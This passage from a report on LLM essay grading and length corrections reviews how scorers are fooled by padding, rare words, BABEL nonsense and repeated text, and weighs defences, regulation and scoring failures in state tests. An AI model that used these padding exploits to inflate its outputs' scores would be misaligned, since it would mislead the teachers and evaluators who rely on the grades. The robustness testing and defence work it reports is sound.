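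Using longer, rarer words was a less reliable way to raise scores. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with such synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the e-rater scores did not change. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) objects that this was a mild test, since 5% of a 200-word essay is ten words.

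Perelman's own test was extreme. In 2014, he and three undergraduates wrote BABEL, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One of its essays read, in part, "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." To get longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. He submitted 38 essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000.

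ETS researchers repeated the test on a larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version was somewhat stricter on three of the five essay tasks. The researchers then trained a detector to separate BABEL essays from genuine ones, and it made no errors in 41,260 test cases. According to the paper's table, it flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, and human raters had marked all but one of those as a 1 or unscorable.

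Perelman replies that the detector addresses a problem that does not exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can still memorise rare words and write at length. Cahill and colleagues concede part of this, noting that essays with a little nonsense mixed in may be harder to catch than pure nonsense.

### Padding tests since 2025

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a newer kind of scorer at ETS. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 15,528 human-scored essays from PERSUADE, and it reached a QWK of 0.87. They then altered the 10,356 test essays in several ways. The table compares their results with those of Walsh and Ivan, whose scorer uses GPT-5 models to check short answers for particular skills and a regression to weight the findings.

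| Change to the text | DeBERTa, essays scored 1–6 | GPT-5-based scorer, answers scored 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text repeated once | +0.93 | −0.29 |
| Whole text repeated twice | +1.28 | |
| Three impressive but empty sentences added | −0.05 | |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 | |
| Sentence added naming the skill tested | | −0.02 |
| Sentences added restating the scenario | | +0.01 |
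| Answer to another question about the same skill | | −0.73 |
| Answer to a question about a different skill | | −1.42 |

After rounding, nearly 80% of the essays that Ravindran and Choi repeated once gained at least a point. The average gain was 0.93, close to the 0.96 that Rangel and Davalos's regression adds for doubling an essay's length. The two methods have little else in common except that both were fitted to human scores of similar student essays.

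The GPT-5-based scorer did not reward repeating the text, but adding a length term would change that. On Rangel and Davalos's coefficients, repetition would lose 0.57 × 0.29 = 0.17 through the model's lower score and gain about 0.96 through length, for a net gain of 0.79. The scales and texts differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that the correction can lead a grader to reward padding it would otherwise mark down.

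Some LLM judges favour padded answers even without a correction for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had models choose between an answer and a version expanded mostly with filler. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the longer version (+0.24 to +0.44), while Anthropic's Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12). All four nearly always preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, so they could recognise missing content. These were direct comparisons rather than rubric scores, but a school should still test its own grader on padded essays before adding any credit for length.

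### Defences and what they cost

The surest defence is to drop the length term, which lowers QWK from 0.758 to 0.621 with 100 calibration essays. Other defences should lower QWK less, but no published study appears to have tested them on corrected LLM grades.

With a cap on the length term, words beyond some limit don't count. The table shows the highest final grade a student could reach by padding alone, calculated from the published coefficients and cut-points.

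| Words counted, at most | Models give 2 | Models give 3 | Models give 4 | Models give 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 600 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

A cap of 450 words removes most of the reward for padding, but it also removes most of the correction's benefit for strong essays, which the models rarely score above 4. Refitting the cut-points would recover some of that benefit. A cap of 600 words would lower the score of a 674-word essay, the median length of those that most models scored much too low, by only about 0.16. But it would still let a student with a 340-word essay gain 0.79 by padding it to the cap. Capping length would reduce agreement by between zero and the 0.137 lost by dropping length.

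**Counting only new text.** A program can leave repeated sentences out of the word count. Few honest students repeat whole sentences, so this should barely affect agreement. When students write about source texts, as in ASAP 2.0, the program should also leave out copied passages. It would still count chatbot text that restates the same point in different words.

Pearson, another testing company, uses a similar idea to catch templates, which are memorised essays with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that counts the words matching neither a known template nor the question. On 106 test responses, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With only 51 to test on, though, the true false-alarm rate could still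 be around 6%.

Rangel and Davalos suggest that a person review extreme scores. This would cover about 27 essays in a batch of 150, but it would miss a student who pads a 3 into a 4. Reviewing every essay that the length term had raised would make more sense. That would mean reading perhaps one essay in five, since a fifth of the sample's essays had 478 words or more. Agreement should not suffer, but the review would take up the teacher's time. Reviewers are also fallible. At Pearson, two raters agreed on whether a response used a template only 77% of the time, partly because nobody recognises a template on first seeing it.

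Sunkavalli recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays, and a check with 20 essays caught four of five shifts caused by changes in model version. But rescoring old essays can't detect that students have started to pad, so a teacher also has to score new essays and refit the correction to them. On ASAP 2.0, refitting with 25 essays instead of 100 would lower QWK from 0.758 to 0.716. Refitting also helps only if the teacher gives no credit for padding, since otherwise the new coefficient will reward it too.

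Pearson's experience suggests that refitting has to continue indefinitely. After each new version of its detector, the detection rate jumped and then declined as test takers switched templates. One encouraging change was that online coaches began telling students that a template alone would not earn a high score and that they had to answer the question in correct English.

Reducing length's influence in training means building or altering the scoring model, which gives up the main convenience of a post-processing correction. *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* (Jeon and Strube, 2021) first showed how much length can help a simple neural network. Such networks usually average their output over all the words in an essay. When Jeon and Strube instead divided the total by the typical length for the task, longer essays produced larger values, and QWK on ASAP rose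 from 0.736 to 0.766.

They then added a measure of content, which compares the essay's words with those of low-, middle- and high-scoring essays:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of word $x$ among essays at one level and $q(x)$ is its share in the student's essay. Using this content measure raised agreement (QWK) to 0.772, and to 0.786 with a stronger language model. But despite the paper's title, the final network still contained the length-sensitive part, and Jeon and Strube never tested it on padded essays. Repeating an essay's text leaves every word's share the same, so the content measure would not change.

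Attempts to remove length's influence directly have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this on five reward models judging answers to school maths problems. When the correct answer was the long one, accuracy rose significantly for three models, in one case from 56.2% to 75.5%, but fell from 83.7% to 46.6% for a fourth. Another approach is to train a scorer on texts designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that this need not reduce accuracy, but that training against small word changes did not reliably protect against inserted content such as padding.

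### Should the rule be secret?

Keeping the correction secret does not reduce agreement at first, and it prevents writers from exploiting the correction until they work it out, which may not take long. Pearson's test takers noticed each update, and people soon reported on forums that the "algorithm had changed". In a school, students can compare grades and word counts with their friends.

Secrecy is also unfair while it lasts. Perelman argues that ETS should tell every applicant what e-rater rewards, because coaching companies already know and wealthier applicants can pay for their advice. ETS's description of the program, that it identifies "essay features related to writing proficiency", was too vague to help the others. A student who loses a grade for writing 250 words instead of 260 has an even stronger claim to an explanation, since a teacher could give it in one sentence.

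The better compromise is to publish the formula, including any cap, and keep private only how the school detects copying and templates. Students need the formula, but not a list of the templates the school can recognise, to understand or challenge a grade. A school worried that students will exploit the formula could publish it for one low-stakes assignment and see whether the essays get longer without getting better.

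## When is an adjusted grade fit to use?

A length-adjusted grade can be a reasonable draft for a teacher who will read the essay before deciding the final grade. It is a poor guide for a student revising an essay, and it shouldn't determine an exam result. Rangel and Davalos hold a similar view, but the workflow they describe for schools is less strict than their warning.

### A workflow and a warning

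Rangel and Davalos suggest that a school score all its essays with a mid-sized model on its own computers. Teachers would then score a few dozen essays for each task, and the school would fit the combination of model score and essay length to the teachers' scores. A person would review the essays with extreme predicted grades. They consider a few dozen locally scored essays a better use of resources than a larger model.

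In the same discussion, they write that they "do not recommend length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions". They explain that a method can raise its QWK by copying the raters' reliance on length. In their ethics statement, they add that no LLM score should inform a consequential decision without human oversight. They still want researchers to report how well length alone predicts the scores, as a check on what the models contribute.

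The advice is consistent only if the workflow is for low-stakes grades. Rangel and Davalos don't say this or define a consequential decision. A term grade can determine whether a student gets into an advanced course. Reviewing only extreme grades also leaves most essays unreviewed, since 82% of the corrected grades were a 2, 3 or 4. A pass mark could easily fall in that range.

The 0.70 convention is meant for scores used in consequential decisions, but the open-weight models reach it only with the feature that Rangel and Davalos would keep out of such decisions. By their results and advice, none of the open-weight methods they tested should be used in an exam.

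Exam candidates would soon learn that the length term rewards longer essays, and they would pad theirs. This is a reason to drop the term, even if that means misgrading more students. The term may restore credit that the models wrongly withhold.

The workflow also leaves the teacher with a lot of reading. In a batch of 150 essays, a teacher who scores 25 and then reviews the 18% of the rest with extreme grades reads about 48. If the teacher scores 100 to get the higher agreement, the total rises to about 109. Fitting a correction for each assignment makes more sense for a whole year group or several schools than for one class.

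### Practice feedback and draft grades

A student revising a draft needs to know which changes would improve it. Adjusting the grade with a length term can mislead the student, because cutting repetition may lower the grade. An offset avoids this problem because it doesn't change how much the grade rises when the essay improves.

A correction can also leave a grade that no longer matches its explanation. Mathew and colleagues found that models' written feedback generally matches their scores, with more praise at high scores and more criticism at low ones. In Rangel and Davalos's test, each model returned a one-sentence rationale with its score. The correction raised one 610-word essay from a 3 to a 4, so its writer would receive a 4 with three rationales written for a 3. For practice, giving students the comments without the adjusted grade may be more useful. Mathew and colleagues say researchers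 still need to establish whether such feedback improves students' writing.

They recommend using current models to support teachers rather than replace them. For a draft grade, the software should show the model's score, the adjusted grade and how much of the change came from length. A teacher who sees that an essay gained a point for 300 words of repetition can take the point away.

Showing teachers the model's draft grades can bias later corrections, though. If a teacher accepts most of the drafts unchanged and the school uses the final grades to refit the formula, agreement will look excellent because the teacher kept the model's grades. Teachers should therefore score calibration and test essays before they see any model score.

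### Remedies that count neither words nor errors

The table compares other remedies with the length correction. Teacher time is based on an assumed five minutes per essay. The models and essays differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Human-scored essays | Teacher time | QWK | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two example essays in the prompt, Llama 3 | 2 | 10 minutes | 0.19 to 0.46 | ASAP stories |
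| Two example essays in the prompt, Llama 4 | 2 | 10 minutes | 0.34 to 0.30 | DREsS |
| Offset, Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 2 hours | 0.20 to about 0.48 (calculated) | ELLIPSE grammar |
| Light fine-tuning, Gemma 3 27B | 480 | 40 hours | 0.70 | TOEFL11 |
| Stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | none | 0.75 | 50 ASAP 2.0 essays |
| Three models with cut-points, no length | 100 | 8 hours | 0.62 | ASAP 2.0 |
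| Three models with cut-points and length | 100 | 8 hours | 0.76 | ASAP 2.0 |

Example essays have had the least predictable effect. Mathew and colleagues' results in the first two rows show opposite effects, but Rangel and Davalos cite two studies in which examples improved agreement substantially. Corsi and colleagues describe one of these, a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues on short essays by second-language writers. GPT-4 needed scored examples in its prompt to agree with human raters nearly as well as they agreed with each other, and it still did worse than a conventional trained scorer.

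The number of examples may explain part of the difference. Two essays can illustrate only two points on a six-point scale. Rangel and Davalos suggest examples at every score level, which would show the model what a 1 and a 6 look like. Twelve examples of ordinary length would add roughly 5,400 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) to every request. At the list price for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, the extra tokens would cost about $1.08 per 1,000 essays. Finding the examples is harder than paying for them, because few essays have a human score of 6.

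Offsets take little effort and are easy to explain, but a school first needs to know whether its model has an average bias worth correcting. Kucia and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model, prompt and data split on ASAP 2.0. In half of them, about ten essays or fewer were enough to detect a bias, while the hardest case took 1,460. A bias that takes more than a thousand essays to detect is too small to be worth correcting. If 50 essays show no clear bias, a school can safely leave the average uncorrected.

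Fine-tuning needs far more human scores than an offset, and it doesn't show what the model has learned. A model trained on scores that favour long essays can learn to favour them too, even with no visible length coefficient. The DeBERTa scorer described earlier did this, giving essays almost a point more when researchers repeated the text. Example essays could have the same effect if the high-scoring ones are all long.

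Pairwise comparison avoids asking the model for a score. The model sees two essays and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In a common version,

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}},$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the estimated qualities of the two essays. A model that gives nearly everything a 3 must still choose, so this can separate essays that direct scoring lumps together. If each of 150 essays appears in ten comparisons, the model makes 750 choices. With Gemma-4-31B, that would cost about 30 cents, against 4 cents for scoring each essay once.

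The method ranks essays, so teachers still have to score some of them to show where each grade begins. It can also favour long essays, as some LLM judges did when they compared padded answers with shorter ones. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that the British company No More Marking has used AI judges in this way for about a year.

If a school is allowed to send student writing to commercial models, using a stronger one is probably the best way to avoid needing a length term. Among open-weight models, paying for a larger one may bring little benefit. Rangel and Davalos found no statistically significant difference between Gemma-4-31B and GLM-5.2 in agreement with human raters, although GLM-5.2 has 24 times as many parameters. Grading 1,000 essays cost $0.29 with Gemma and $1.83 with GLM-5.2.

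### Why results from elsewhere may not carry over

Corsi and colleagues' October 2026 study of undergraduate marking shows that one good result guarantees little. They tested 27 prompts on each of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The prompts combined three options for each of three choices: how much of the rubric to include, whether to describe the usual spread of marks, and how to arrive at a mark.

No prompt was best for all three models. Including the full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100 and made almost no difference to the other two. Instructing the models not to crowd marks into the middle improved none of them. A model's best prompt at one university was not reliably its best at another. Gemini did best without a rubric overall, but at Cambridge its best prompt included the full rubric.

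Agreement may have been higher at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan in small part because of the spread of grades, since more Cambridge marks fell in the 60s, where the models were most accurate. The researchers calculated that this difference explained only 12% of the gap in average error. Even among assignments that humans had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

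They conclude that validation done elsewhere doesn't justify using a model's grades locally. But inconsistent human marking could partly explain the differences in accuracy between universities, because any model would appear less accurate where markers were less consistent. Earlier studies of British psychology marking found correlations between two markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. The study had only one final mark for each assignment, so it can't distinguish inconsistent marking from a model's failure to grade by local standards.

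Claude's average harshness carried over between universities better than its agreement with human markers did. On average, it marked 4.2 points too low at Cambridge, 3.4 at Manchester Metropolitan and 3.7 at Nottingham, so adding the single offset of 3.9 points would bring its average mark at each to within half a point of the human average. Its harshness may have been similar because the prompt told it how marks were usually distributed at each university. These results suggest that a school could start with an offset from similar schools and check it on a few of its own essays. Borrowing a length coefficient this way would be riskier.

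Checking one model's grades with a second model is no substitute for local evidence, because models can share the same errors. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models agreed with one another most and with human markers least.

### Checks before the grades count

A school should test a correction on essays it left out of the fitting. Testing takes more human scoring than fitting does. If the true QWK of the corrected grades is 0.758, the school needs roughly 200 test essays for a 95% interval to typically stay above 0.70. With 50, it could still measure the average error to within about 0.2 points and notice a badly wrong correction. Two teachers should score some of the test essays independently, because otherwise the school won't know what level of agreement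 is realistic.

The school should fit and test the correction separately for each essay task, to avoid a failure like the one on car-free cities. But local fitting is risky when few essays have been scored. Corsi and colleagues chose among 27 prompts using only 27 complete Cambridge assignments, and they warn that the prompt that appeared best may have done so by luck. A school with few scored essays should estimate one or two numbers rather than choose among dozens of methods.

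The school should also report how well length alone does on the same test essays. If it got 0.72 with the full correction and 0.71 with length alone, it would have little reason to use the model's scores. Christodoulou and Wheadon use a ten-word spelling test to illustrate why high agreement is not enough. Different markers would agree almost perfectly on the result, but it would show little about how well a student writes.

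Every change of model or prompt requires a new fit and a new test. A school may have to change models even if it doesn't want to. Before Rangel and Davalos had finished measuring costs, seven of their 18 open-weight models disappeared from the hosting service they used. A correction that averages three models stops working if any one of them disappears. A school can prevent this by keeping copies of the models on its own computers, but its students and assignments can still change.

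The school also needs a plan for missing scores. GLM-5.2 returned a valid score for 98% of essays, so about three essays in a batch of 150 would have no score. Rangel and Davalos could exclude such essays from their analysis, but a teacher has to grade them. Repeating the request can also change the result. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark the same assignments five times, the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of them, depending on the model.

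The same test should compare groups of students and include some padded essays. A history department or an elementary school would have to produce most of the evidence itself, because few published studies cover essays like theirs. Of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, only seven involved essays for content courses and only three focused on elementary school pupils.

### What testing standards and the law require

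The 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer is best known for its 0.70 threshold for agreement with human scores, but agreement is only one of its five kinds of evidence. Test makers should also examine whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, how scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalize across tasks and test forms, and how they affect different groups. A length correction does well on agreement with ASAP 2.0 raters and fairly well across tasks. Its fit with the purpose of a writing test is doubtful, and nobody appears to have compared corrected grades with independent measures of writing.

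Ofqual (2026), the exam regulator in England, restated in January that using AI as the only way to determine a student's mark doesn't comply with its regulations, so meeting a threshold isn't enough there. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who makes judgments. Gateway, an awarding body, applies the rule to all its qualifications, including work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

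Correcting the grade probably doesn't change this, because even if teachers scored the 100 essays used to fit the formula, none of them has judged the next candidate's essay. The rule applies to regulated qualifications, so it doesn't stop a teacher from using an adjusted grade for practice homework.

In Tes, a British education magazine, the regulator Ofqual describes AI as promising for quality assurance and for training markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high-stakes marking". Ofqual is concerned about trust as well as accuracy. The e-Assessment Association (eAA), the trade body for digital testing, is keener to move ahead. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that the task now is to build the evidence and governance needed to adopt AI at scale. An adjusted grade would suit quality assurance, where it could flag human marks that look wrong without replacing them.

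The EU's AI Act allows AI marking but classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer a student's learning. Providers must manage risks, document how their systems work, test their accuracy and make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output and must know that they may come to rely on it too much. A school that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a grading system may take on a provider's duties.

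The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work and don't materially influence a decision. A system that drafts grades would have difficulty qualifying, since a draft grade is meant to influence the final one. The Act, as passed in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so schools should check which date is in force.

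### Scoring failures in 2025 and 2026

Recent failures in American state tests show why a good average is not enough. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that AI grading produced wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's MCAS tests. The state blamed a temporary technical problem. According to a summary of the report, a teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in July, including a 0 out of 7 for an essay that deserved a 6.

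Fewer than one essay in 500 was affected, so overall agreement with human scores would barely have changed. A random check of 200 essays would have had a 69% chance of missing every faulty score. The state found the problem because schools saw preliminary results and had time to question them.

Texas has had a longer dispute over its STAAR tests. The state introduced an automated scoring engine in December 2023, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. Schools requested 2,758 rescores of written reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). Human rescoring in 2026 raised more than 13,300 scores, about a fifth of those requested.

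These figures don't show that the machine graded worse than people. Humans review only a quarter of all scores but had given 42% of those that later rose. However, they may have handled the harder answers, and schools chose which scores to challenge. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written reading answers. That isn't the error rate, because nobody rescored most of the answers.

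State officials say that the engine is not generative AI, so the dispute does not test LLM graders, but it does show what human scoring costs at scale. The state estimates that scoring by hand would require four to five times as many people and an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, or about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading tests.

New Jersey once gave each piece of writing both a machine score and a human score, and a second person read it if the two differed widely. GovTech reports that the state has since moved away from double scoring. It is expensive, but it checks every student's grade, whereas a calibration set only checks the formula. If an exam board can't afford it, students at least need a way to have a person reread their essay, and schools need to know they can request this.
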